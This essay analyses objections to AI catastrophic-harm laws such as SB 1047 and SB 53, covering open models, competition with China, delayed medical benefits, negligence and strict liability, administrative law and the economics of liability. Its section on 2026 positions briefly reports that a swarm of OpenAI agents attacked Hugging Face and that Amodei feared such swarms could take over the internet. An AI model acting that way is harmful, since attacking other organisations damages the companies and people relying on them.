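Some opponents argue that the rules would make the public less safe. Jeremy Howard, chief executive of the research laboratory Answer.AI, made this argument about open models, whose weights anyone can download. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), he wrote that open development lets more experts find and fix dangers, and that nearly all academic research on AI, including safety research, depends on open software. He argued that if fear of liability leads developers to keep their models closed, outsiders have less to study and a few large companies become single points of failure.

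Howard added that developers cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse a general-purpose tool, any more than the maker of a word processor can. Making developers liable for misuse would in practice leave such tools to big businesses with well-funded lawyers. Lofgren (2024), a Democratic member of Congress from California, expected large developers to respond by no longer releasing open models, which many smaller companies rely on.

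Bailey made a related point about strong models in general, calling their development the best way to improve defences. For example, a hospital's security team might use a new model to find a flaw in the patient records system before a thief does. If a rule delays the model by three months, the flaw may stay open three months longer.

But attackers may be waiting for the same model, so this version of the objection holds only if releasing it helps defenders more than attackers. Whether it does probably depends on the danger. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers within days, whereas a new vaccine takes much longer to reach as many people. Howard's letter describes what defenders gain from open models but does not compare it with what attackers gain.

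Wiener replied that his bill would not ban open models. He said developers had to be able to shut a model down only while they controlled it, and that he had amended the bill to make this clear. A month later, a16z countered that the exception covered modified versions of a model but not the original. The final text resolved the dispute by exempting copies that others had downloaded. Howard's worry about liability remained, because a developer still had to take reasonable care before publishing weights that it could never take back.

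Other opponents were more concerned about China. a16z told Wiener that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up with the best American models, and Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that the firm's campaign website claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". For this objection to hold, the bill must slow American developers enough that they lose the lead, and the new leader must be more dangerous to the public. The professors wrote in their letter that SB 1047 was less restrictive than similar rules in Europe and China. If so, American developers would still face looser rules, but the letter doesn't compare the rules in detail.

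The argument about foreign rivals also weakens the argument about medicine. If a Chinese company would quickly offer an equally good model, patients could benefit from that model instead, and few people would die because of the delay. An objector can still make both arguments by showing that the foreign model would be unavailable to American hospitals or less safe.

### Postponing an end to most disease

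In his manifesto, Andreessen also calls AI a "universal problem solver" and says that medicine is in the Stone Age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. On this view, regulators might delay a technology that would end most disease or stop another catastrophe, such as a pandemic.

If such a technology would prevent 20 million deaths a year, each week of delay would result in about 385,000 deaths, more than in many of the disasters the laws are meant to prevent. But a rule that delays one model by a week does not necessarily delay the technology by a week. A cure for most disease would probably depend on many models, experiments and clinical trials, and researchers might make up the lost week elsewhere, so the objector has to show that the rule would delay the cure itself.

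The pandemic argument depends on a pandemic starting during the delay. If a severe pandemic has a 2 per cent chance of starting in any year, the chance that one starts during a six-month delay to a model that could stop it is about 1 per cent. That risk would matter if the pandemic could kill millions, but it is much smaller than if a pandemic were certain to come.

Wiener's letter is about innovation in general, but one of its arguments applies here. He argued that a catastrophe could destroy public trust, and that the industry might then lose its freedom to experiment. If one AI disaster led governments to ban advanced models for ten years, the ban would delay the cure far longer than any disclosure law would. This is also speculation, though it depends on the same assumption of very powerful AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled how long a delay is worth accepting when the technology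 could either save or end an enormous number of lives.

### What the speakers stand to gain

Most parties to this dispute had something at stake. a16z told Wiener that it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) asked for the veto on behalf of hundreds of investment firms and the companies they fund. OpenAI was one of the developers the bill targeted, and Howard runs a laboratory that does business in California. Newsom governs a state that, by his count, is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, signed R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*.

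The supporters had interests too. Senator Scott Wiener was defending his own bill. His office named the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice among the bill's sponsors, and groups that campaign about the dangers of AI gain attention and donations when people take those dangers seriously. Russell directs a university centre devoted to making AI compatible with human interests.

An objector's interest in the outcome is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't make them false. a16z may know better than any legislator what start-ups pay their lawyers, but it also has a reason to exaggerate. Y Combinator's letter, for example, warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener correctly answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie under oath, so an honest mistake would not be a crime. a16z accepted most of this but argued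 that officers would still be nervous about swearing to uncertain predictions, a milder worry about deterrence that Wiener's answer didn't refute.

Companies in the same industry may also want different rules. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, took opposite sides on SB 3444, an Illinois bill about developers' liability.

### Positions in 2026

By September 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories were calling for slower development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay published on 12 September, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared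 that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax” and a “SICK conspiracy”*. The July attack did far less damage than that.

Altman's reasoning had moved a long way from his company's 2024 letter, which warned that SB 1047 could make America lose its lead. He accepted that the public would wait longer for some benefits, but wrote, "Pacing will be well worth this cost", and added that no amount of competitive pressure on America could justify recklessness.

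The executives' statements are weak evidence for any particular law. An executive can favour slower development across the industry and still oppose a bill that burdens only some companies or gives officials too much power. The statements also don't show that the 2024 objections were wrong when companies made them, since the models, the evidence of danger and the proposed rules have all changed since then.

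President Donald Trump rejected the calls on 14 September. He said the idea that AI could take over the world was a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also argued that China would benefit from American restrictions.

Whether regulation would bankrupt the industry depends on the regulation. SB 53's fines would not ruin a large developer, but a long ban on new models might ruin one that had borrowed heavily to build data centres. Even if that developer went bankrupt and its shareholders lost everything, the public could lose little if another company bought the models and kept them running.

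Trump said that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). This is an argument against new laws rather than against all government power over the companies. It resembles a16z's point in 2024 that existing statutes already prohibited biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Those statutes punish the attacker, however, and don't require a developer to test its model beforehand.

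Vice President JD Vance suspected the companies' motives, saying it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" for so many of them to beg the government for regulation. He may have a point, since an established developer can gain from rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The public could then lose through weaker competition, even though the largest companies welcomed the law. This risk depends partly on a law's thresholds. The revenue threshold in SB 53, for example, spares a new competitor most of the direct burden.

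Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go much further than disclosure. They announced a bill that would permanently ban AI systems smarter than any human and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The objection is stronger against a pause than against SB 53, because a pause is meant to delay models. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, had said that there should be "rules and guardrails" but that slowing AI development was an "impossible endeavor".

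The November midterm elections are a poor guide to what Congress will do about AI, because opinion on the issue does not divide neatly by party. Lofgren and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, both Democrats, opposed SB 1047. In September CBS News reported that a growing number of Republicans were sceptical of more capable models, and that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, attended the same Washington meeting on keeping AI in the service of people.

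Opinion polls can measure whether people would accept slower progress for more safety, but their answers may depend heavily on what they imagine giving up. Someone willing to wait a year for a better phone assistant might refuse to wait a year for a cancer drug. A poll's sponsor can word the question to suggest either one, so readers need to know the exact wording and who paid for the poll. Even a well-worded poll shows only which trade people would accept, because respondents have no special knowledge of how many deaths a rule would prevent or cause.

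## Whether the law already counts benefits lost to the public

The objection that these rules could do the public more harm than good is weaker if the judge or official who applies a provision must consider what people would lose without the model. That duty depends on the provision's wording and on who applies it. A jury deciding whether a developer took reasonable care may weigh the model's benefits, but a legislature writing the rule has no legal duty to do so.

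### Reasonable care

SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care", a phrase from the law of negligence. The best-known explanation of it comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside her. Two men from a tug readjusted her mooring lines, which soon gave way, and all six barges drifted off. A tanker's propeller then broke a hole in her hull. Tugs nearby could have kept her afloat with their pumps, but the bargee, who looked after her, had gone ashore the evening before. Nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and she sank.

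In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit had to decide whether a barge's owner shared the blame for its sinking. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand put no numbers in the formula. He reasoned that crews were constantly moving barges in and out of a busy wartime harbour, so it was fair to expect a bargee aboard during working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss. Hand left open whether a bargee also had to stay aboard at night.

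An AI developer might face a similar choice about a filter that blocks detailed questions on dangerous viruses. Suppose the filter costs $3 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. It prevents $10 million in expected losses, more than it costs, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. But the filter may also block vaccine researchers, and the delay to their work may cost patients the equivalent of $20 million. If that loss counts as part of the burden, the burden is $23 million, and reasonable care doesn't require the filter.

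Hand only hinted at whose losses belong in B, the burden of taking precautions. He wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", which gave some weight to the freedom of a man who was not a party to the case. But an employer usually pays for such restrictions through wages, so the remark doesn't show that Hand would have counted losses to strangers.

The Restatement (Second) of Torts gives a clearer answer. This summary of American common law, written by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute, isn't binding, but state courts often follow it. Under section 291, a risk is unreasonable if it outweighs what the law regards as the usefulness of the act. Under section 292, usefulness depends on the social value of the interest the act serves, the chance that the act will serve it, and the chance that a less dangerous course would serve it adequately. Under section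 293, the size of the risk depends on the social value of the interests in danger, the chance of harm, its extent, and the number of people it may affect.

Social value includes more than the actor's own gain. An ambulance driver taking a patient to hospital may reasonably run a risk that would be unreasonable for a driver delivering bread. A jury that follows these sections could therefore count the benefit to patients waiting for a vaccine.

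The developer may still lose under the last factor in section 292, because it can't defend a dangerous release by pointing to benefits it could have provided more safely. Suppose the developer could let verified laboratories bypass the filter for another $4 million, which would cut the patients' loss from $20 million to $2 million. The full burden would then be $9 million, less than the $10 million in expected harm, so a careful developer would install the filter and verify the laboratories.

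Nobody in the courtroom would represent the patients directly. The developer would have to raise their losses in its defence, and it would have a reason to exaggerate them. The jury might also never consider those losses. When a company has broken a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). A developer that skipped a legally required test could therefore lose before the jury considered the model's benefits. Following every regulation, however, usually doesn't prove that a company took enough care.

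Judges can also consider the public's losses before a case reaches a jury. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that some courts have shielded gun makers and other manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought this liability would harm society. A court could do the same for an AI developer whose model helped an attacker. Courts in other states might let the case proceed, and there is little case law on general-purpose models to show which approach will prevail.

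### Unreasonable risk

SB 1047 and the RAISE bill of June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. If a court gave the phrase its ordinary meaning in negligence law, a developer could argue that a small risk was reasonable in a model likely to lead to new medicines. The ban would then be much less strict than a ban on any risk of critical harm.

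A judge might read the phrase more narrowly and conclude that, because the bills are about catastrophes, only the probability and scale of the harm matter. No court has settled the question, since neither ban took effect. One part of the FRONTIER Act is clearer, because it would require verifiers to compare a model's anticipated benefits with its catastrophic risk.

### Strict liability and useful dangers

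Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm even if it was careful, so it can't escape liability by showing that a precaution would have deprived the public of too much benefit. The court can consider the model's benefits only when deciding whether strict liability applies.

Section 520 of the Second Restatement lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous and therefore subject to strict liability. The first five are the degree of risk, the likely scale of the harm, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, and whether it suits the place where it happens. The sixth is the extent to which the activity's dangers outweigh its value to the community. A developer could use this last factor to argue that a model with large medical benefits should fall under negligence instead.

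The Third Restatement no longer lists an activity's value as a factor. Under section 20, strict liability depends on whether the activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether the activity is uncommon. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argues that training the largest models could meet both conditions. Training them is certainly uncommon, but a court might instead consider their use, which is common. The choice of Restatement matters most for a model that is both very dangerous and very valuable. A court following the Second Restatement could excuse such a model from strict liability because of its value, while a court following the Third could not rely on that factor.

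Weil responds to the worry that strict liability would discourage innovation by arguing that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable. That argument may fail when most of the good consists of external benefits, which developers aren't paid for.

Courts have so far been cautious about strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts hesitate to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and usually won't hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its control. A developer keeps control of a model it runs on its own computers, but weights that anyone can download resemble an object already sold. If courts accepted that comparison, a developer might face strict liability for a model it can still switch off but not for released weights, which it can't recall.

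In product liability law, comment k to section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts protects makers of useful products that nobody can make completely safe with current knowledge. A maker that prepares such a product properly and gives adequate warnings is not strictly liable for the harm it does. The leading example is the rabies vaccine. It could cause serious injury, but selling it was justified because untreated rabies kills.

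An AI developer would have trouble using this protection. Most courts don't treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one, so section 402A and its exception might not apply. If they do, the developer must still show that the danger was unavoidable, which would be hard if a cheap filter would have removed it. The risk also falls on different people. A patient bitten by a rabid dog both bears the vaccine's risk and gets its benefit, but the victims of an attack planned with an AI model may never have used the model.

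### People who lose a benefit can rarely sue

A patient whose treatment never arrives usually has no legal claim, because American law generally doesn't oblige a company to help strangers. Suppose a model prevents 1,000 deaths and causes 10. The families of the 10 may sue the developer, but the law doesn't make the 1,000 people the model saved contribute to the damages.

Patients suing the government have also failed to establish a right to treatment. In the D.C. Circuit's *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007), an association sued the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get terminally ill people access to drugs that had passed only the first phase of human testing. A divided panel sided with the patients in 2006, but the full court ruled against them eight to two, according to FDA Law Blog's *D.C. Circuit Court Rules in Abigail Alliance Case*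 (2007). The majority found no fundamental right to experimental drugs in American history and tradition.

Without a fundamental right at stake, the government only had to show that its policy was rationally related to a legitimate aim. Protecting patients from potentially unsafe drugs met that test, as Insure Reinsure reports. The two dissenters thought the case concerned "a right to save one's life", according to SCOTUSblog, whereas the majority saw a narrow claim to drugs not yet shown to be safe.

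A patient who challenged an AI law would probably have a weaker case than the Abigail Alliance did. The Alliance's members could name the drugs they wanted, but a patient harmed by a delayed model may be waiting for a drug that no one has discovered. A court might also doubt that the model would have led to the drug in time.

People harmed by AI can also find it hard to sue. If a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. But the victim would have a claim if the evidence were found, while the patient would have no claim even with evidence.

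### What federal agencies must consider

People who lose a benefit have a better chance in court when a federal agency has taken it away. In the late 1980s carmakers and others, including a free-market think tank called the Competitive Enterprise Institute, asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to relax the fuel-economy standard for 1990 cars from 27.5 to 26.5 miles per gallon. The institute argued that the stricter standard would lead to smaller cars and more deaths. NHTSA kept the standard, and the institute sued together with Consumer Alert, whose members included car buyers. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, allowed the case to proceed.

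In 1992, the court sent the decision back to NHTSA in *Competitive Enterprise Institute and Consumer Alert v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*. Williams (1992) wrote for the majority that the agency had to refute at least one of four statements: that the standard constrained carmakers, that carmakers would respond by making smaller cars, that large cars would become harder to get, and that large cars are safer. The objection that catastrophic-harm rules for AI could do the public more harm than good depends on a similar chain of claims.

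NHTSA also argued that buyers could get large cars from another manufacturer. Williams compared this to telling hungry people to eat cake, since Chrysler had largely left the large-car market and foreign makers faced the same standard on their American sales. The argument that a rival will replace a withheld AI model has the same problem, because a rival bound by the same rule may withhold its own model too.

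The court allowed NHTSA to accept more deaths in exchange for fuel savings, as long as it was open about the choice. Williams wrote that the agency could have accepted that the standard might cause, for example, 200 to 500 deaths a year and judged the fuel savings worth it. Chief Judge Abner Mikva dissented in part because he thought NHTSA had answered the safety argument and his colleagues were replacing its judgement with their own. He pointed to evidence that Ford would not change its plans for 1990 whatever the agency decided.

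NHTSA then kept the same standard but explained it more fully, and a different panel upheld it in 1995. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEIs CAFE Litigation* (2011), the losing side's own account, describes the judges as troubled by the agency's treatment of safety but willing to defer to the agency.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a similar dispute over ground-level ozone, which damages the lungs but also blocks some of the sun's ultraviolet rays. The EPA set a stricter ozone limit in 1997 without counting the skin cancers and cataracts that the extra ultraviolet light might cause. The relevant statute required it to consider "all identifiable effects" of a pollutant on public health, and the D.C. Circuit held in *American Trucking v. EPA* (1999) that this included good effects. If a limit prevented 500 deaths from lung disease and caused 50 from skin cancer, the agency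 would have to consider both numbers.

The judges also rejected the EPA's reasons for giving studies of the benefit no weight. The agency had said the effect was hard to measure and probably small, yet it had counted harms it couldn't measure either. The D.C. Circuit saw no reason to demand better evidence of benefits than of harms. An AI developer could use this standard to answer an official who accepted a rough guess about bioweapons but demanded clinical trials before counting a medical benefit.

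That part of the ruling survived a rehearing, according to ELR's *American Trucking Ass'n v. EPA*. In 2001 the Supreme Court reversed other parts of the decision and confirmed that the EPA must ignore the cost of compliance when it sets these limits. Depending on its statute, an agency may therefore have to count harm to health while ignoring companies' costs. The EPA eventually considered the ultraviolet benefit and reaffirmed its limit, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group that supported the limit.

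The Supreme Court's ruling in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) is the broadest of the three. Congress had told the EPA to regulate mercury and other hazardous pollutants from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA made that finding without considering cost, which it left for later. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the EPA should have considered cost from the start. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that cost could include harm the regulation itself did to health, as well as companies' expenses, and that a regulation which did much more harm than good could not be appropriate.

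The four dissenters in *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency* thought the EPA had considered cost thoroughly at later stages. The agency had estimated that the rule's measurable benefits were worth up to $80 billion a year, as much as nine times the cost. But Kagan (2015), writing for them, agreed that an agency must consider cost in some way before it imposes a large burden, unless Congress has indicated otherwise, though it doesn't have to carry out a formal cost-benefit analysis. In 2016 the EPA considered cost and reached the same conclusion.

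### Imminent catastrophic risk

Both federal texts would allow someone to halt a model because of an "imminent catastrophic risk", a phrase that leaves less room to consider benefits than "appropriate" or "unreasonable". Read literally, it concerns only how large the harm would be and how soon it might come, so a model's value to cancer researchers wouldn't affect whether it applies.

The benefits could still affect what the Secretary of Commerce did next. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict a model instead of suspending it, and a court could ask why a narrower order was not enough. If hospitals had shown that they relied on the model, an order that ignored this reliance would be open to the same criticism as NHTSA's decision. The Secretary could answer that the danger was worse than the interruption, if the record supported that claim.

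Court review would offer little help against a short order. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would expire after 45 days, while the dispute over fuel economy for 1990 cars didn't end until 1995. Even a fast court might rule too late for a patient who needed the model that month, so the bill's quick hearing would matter more than a later lawsuit.

Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would decide before the model was stopped. American judges normally consider whether an injunction would serve the public interest, unless the statute directs them otherwise. A hospital's dependence on the model would be relevant, but the developer would have to present evidence of it, while the government would present evidence of the danger.

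The export-control power that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models in June probably offers less protection than either text. Congress has exempted decisions under the main export-control statute from the usual rules on court review of agencies, so a user who lost access could not easily have argued, as the car buyers did, that officials had overlooked benefits the public would lose. If a new federal law replaced this power with one that courts could review, officials might have to explain such losses more often.

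### State offices and legislatures

The three rulings on fuel, ozone and mercury bind only federal agencies. The Commerce Department would have to follow them when writing minimum requirements for safety frameworks. As an executive department, it must also follow presidential orders that require a cost-benefit analysis for major rules, including those with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million. A developer could not sue to enforce those orders, but it could use a poor analysis as evidence that the department had acted arbitrarily. In *Michigan v. EPA*, an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Grossman (2015) therefore expected the mercury ruling to change little for executive agencies and much more for independent ones, such as financial regulators.

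State agencies follow their state's administrative law. California and New York generally require their agencies to assess the economic effects of proposed regulations, so New York's office might have to consider developers' costs before it added reporting duties under the RAISE Act. These assessments might still leave out the harm to a patient in another state who gets a medicine later. An objector would have to check the state's rules on what its agencies count.

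Legislatures have none of these duties. California's legislators set SB 53's thresholds themselves, and no court can send the act back because they failed to estimate the benefits it might delay. As with the FDA's policy on experimental drugs, a court would normally ask only whether the law had a rational connection to a legitimate aim. Preventing mass deaths easily meets that test. The objection about lost public benefits is therefore mainly a way to persuade legislators to amend the law when they wrote the duty in full themselves.

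In Europe, the principle of proportionality bars legislators and the Commission from restricting people more than their aim requires. If the Commission asked a provider to withdraw a model when a filter would have been enough, the provider could raise this in court. But judges often give legislators and regulators considerable latitude in technical matters, so the principle doesn't guarantee a full comparison of lives lost and saved.

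### One state's law and everyone else's loss

Critics of state AI laws complain that one state can burden the whole country. A patient in Ohio has no vote in California, but may wait longer for a treatment if a California law delays a model. American courts restrict state laws that burden trade between states. They do this under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine they infer from Congress's power to regulate that trade.

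The leading recent case is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which farm groups challenged California voters' ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Most of the pork sold in California came from other states. The groups accepted that the ban didn't discriminate against out-of-state producers, according to Midpage's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, but argued that a state may not in practice control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected the idea that such effects make a law almost automatically invalid, according to NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023).

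SB 53 would probably survive the same argument. It imposes the same duties on a large developer in San Francisco as on one in Seattle, so it doesn't favour California's companies. Unlike the pig farmers, many of the developers it affects are in California and can lobby the state's legislators or vote for different ones.

The farm groups' other argument relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 case. Under *Pike*, courts can strike down a law that treats all companies alike if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The challenge to the pork law failed, but no single view of this test won a majority. Three justices doubted that judges should ever weigh costs in other states against benefits at home, according to Venable's *Could Texas Ban the Sale of Union-Made Goods?* (2023). The Chief Justice noted in his separate opinion that a majority still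 thought courts could do so, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant*.

A developer can therefore still bring a *Pike* challenge, but *Pike* fits the public-cost objection poorly because it counts burdens on interstate trade, and a patient's lost treatment may not qualify. SB 53 would also be hard to challenge this way, because publishing a safety plan imposes little burden. A state ban on releasing risky models would be easier to challenge, especially if the developer could not block users in that state alone and had to withhold the model everywhere, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

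The protection crosses state lines as well. If a California law stops a model from helping someone release a virus in Los Angeles, people in Ohio avoid the epidemic too. An objector who counts what Ohio's patients lose under the law therefore has to include this protection.

Congress could settle the matter by overriding state laws. The case for doing so is partly democratic, because its members represent both the patients who might wait longer for treatment and the people a disaster might kill. Congress could also set one rule for the whole country. Without a federal rule, developers will tend to follow the strictest state on each point. For example, a company that meets New York's deadline for reporting an incident also meets California's longer one. Meeting the shorter deadline is a small burden, but one state's ban on a model could deprive users everywhere of large benefits. The case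 for overriding state laws is therefore much stronger for powers to stop models than for disclosure rules.

Preemption reduces the public's losses only if the federal law is less burdensome or spares developers duplicate work. A federal licensing system could delay models far longer than SB 53 does. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers would save some paperwork, and the public would lose whatever protection those laws provide.

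A federal law on disclosure and audits might also leave developers facing up to 50 versions of negligence law. Each state's courts decide when a company must pay for someone else's misuse of its product, and they already disagree in cases involving guns. To make liability uniform, Congress would have to override those state rules too, and a broad override could leave victims unable to sue even a careless developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures may protect companies that comply with safety regulations, but advise caution because lawsuits can encourage precautions that regulators failed to require.

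## How strongly duties and liability deter deployment

A developer subject to a catastrophic-harm rule decides whether to release a model by comparing what it stands to gain and lose itself, not what everyone does. It can therefore withhold a model that would benefit the public overall, or release one that would do more harm than good.

### What the developer counts and what society counts

Let *π* be the profit a developer expects from releasing a model, before any legal costs. *L* is the liability it expects to pay, and *C* is the cost of complying with the rule. The developer releases the model if

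*π > L + C*

Now let *B* be the external benefit and *H* the expected external harm. Society gains from the release if

*π + B > H + C*

The second condition includes only the real cost of compliance, such as the time of engineers and auditors who could have done other work. It excludes fines, which are a cost to the developer but not to society as a whole, because the state receives the money. Strictly, the left side should also include whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay, but the examples below set this gain at zero.

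Subtracting the developer's net gain (*π − L − C*) from society's (*π + B − H − C*) leaves *B − (H − L)*, which is the external benefit minus the harm the developer doesn't pay for. If the external benefit is larger than this unpaid harm, the developer is too reluctant to release the model, and if it is smaller, the developer is too eager. Making a developer pay for all the harm therefore gives it exactly the right incentive only when the model has no external benefit.

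Suppose a model would earn its developer $2 million, provide $10 million in benefits to others and cause $5 million in expected harm. If the developer has no compliance costs but is liable for all the harm, it withholds the model because its expected liability exceeds its profit. Society then forgoes a net benefit of $7 million (2 + 10 − 5).

A second model also has a profit of $2 million and an expected harm of $5 million, from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 billion disaster, but its external benefit is only $1 million. The developer has only $1 billion in assets, so its expected liability is $1 million. Because its profit exceeds that liability, it releases the model, and society loses an expected $2 million (2 + 1 − 5).

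The developer would have released the model in the first case if its expected liability had been below $2 million, and would not have released it in the second if its expected liability had been above that amount. A legislator who doesn't know the external benefit can't tell whether liability should be lowered or raised.

A developer can also make the model safer, which is the purpose of liability. Suppose a $500,000 filter would cut the first model's expected harm from $5 million to $1 million. The developer would then expect to pay $1.5 million for the filter and liability, so it would install the filter and release the model. Society would gain $10.5 million, compared with $7 million if the model were released without the filter. But if the filter also blocked half the useful work, the external benefit would fall to $5 million and society's gain to $5.5 million. The developer would still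 install it, because it isn't paid for the work the filter blocks.

### Can a valuable model pay for its harms?

In the first example, the model creates $12 million of value and $5 million of expected harm, but its developer keeps only $2 million of the value. The developer would therefore lose money under strict liability, although Weil argues that a model worth more than its harms should still be profitable. To pay for the harm and still profit, the developer would have to keep more than $5 million of the value, or about 42 per cent.

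Innovators may keep far less than that. Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, the figure Andreessen cited. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices. At that rate, a developer that had to pay for all the harm would release a model only if it did at least 50 times as much good as harm. A model with $1 billion in benefits to society and $100 million in expected harm would bring its developer only $20 million, so the developer would withhold it and society would lose a net benefit of $900 million.

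That calculation probably makes strict liability look worse than it would be. Nordhaus's figure measures only profits above the normal return on investment. More importantly, developers can raise prices. If a hospital values a model at $1 million a year and pays $200,000 for it, the developer could charge $300,000 to cover its liability and keep the hospital's business. Rivals facing the same liability would have to raise their prices too. But the developer can't charge people who avoid an infection because a treated patient didn't pass it on. Weil's argument therefore holds up fairly well for benefits to customers but poorly for benefits to everyone else.

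The second example supports Weil, since a developer that had to cover the whole expected harm would have withheld that model. Ordinary strict liability wouldn't have deterred the developer enough, because it could not have paid for the whole harm. Weil proposed two remedies for this problem. Courts could award punitive damages after smaller accidents, based on the size of the disaster that might have happened, and developers of dangerous models could have to buy insurance. He wanted an insurer involved partly because it would be more cautious than some developers. However, an insurer earns nothing from external benefits, so the same requirement could stop the valuable model in the first example.

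Weil expected SB 1047's safeguards to inhibit open-source development, perhaps substantially, but thought the danger of releasing the weights of powerful models justified this.

Other economists worry more that companies will release models too readily. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of getting AI agents to do a task is falling faster than the cost of having people check the result. A company then gains by using agents whose work nobody has checked, while the public bears part of the risk. They recommend liability rules that make companies pay for rare, very large losses. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how often companies do this.

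### What liability did to research and patents

The best evidence on how companies respond to liability comes from other industries, and it doesn't show that liability generally suppresses innovation. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At the average level of liability costs in their sample, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15 per cent, for example from 4 per cent of sales to 4.6 per cent. At very high levels, liability lowered that share.

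One explanation for the increase is that a company facing lawsuits over a dangerous product has a reason to invent a safer one. But the study compares different companies in the same period, so the cause could run the other way. Companies that develop many new products may face more lawsuits because those products are unfamiliar. Viscusi, who co-wrote the study, conceded in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012) that cause and effect were hard to separate. He also took a gloomier view of the results, arguing that high liability costs shut down innovation and that courts seem to treat new risks more harshly than familiar ones.

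In an earlier experiment of his, judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new products were safer on average. If judges treat AI the same way, a developer could expect to pay for more harm than its model causes.

*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) has a stronger design because it follows changes in the law. Several American states have capped damages for pain and suffering, which reduces what doctors can lose in malpractice suits. Galasso and Luo used inventors' addresses to link medical patents to states, then compared states with and without caps. Patenting of medical instruments was about 14 per cent lower under a cap, according to the Cato Institute's brief on the study. The economists' explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make mistakes less likely, so demand for those devices falls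 when the fear subsides. The effect was strongest in the medical fields where doctors were most likely to face a claim.

Hospitals and banks might respond to liability for AI accidents in the same way, by demanding safer models. But a catastrophic-harm provision changes what the developer owes, whereas the caps changed what doctors owed. The study also found no effect on the highest-quality patents, which probably matter most to patients.

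Lawsuits against the manufacturer itself have a clearer deterrent effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a large group of suits over one category of device, it became about 40 per cent less likely to apply for approval of a new product in that category. The litigation lasted about seven years on average. Competitors also applied less often, though the drop was smaller.

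The decline was limited to that category. The companies kept introducing other devices, even technically similar ones, and their patenting did not slow. Applications recovered soon after the suits ended, and the newer devices were safer. To check that the suits caused the decline, the economists used two changes that affected how likely companies were to be sued. One was a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that blocked many state-law claims over devices that had passed the strictest federal review. Both checks supported the finding.

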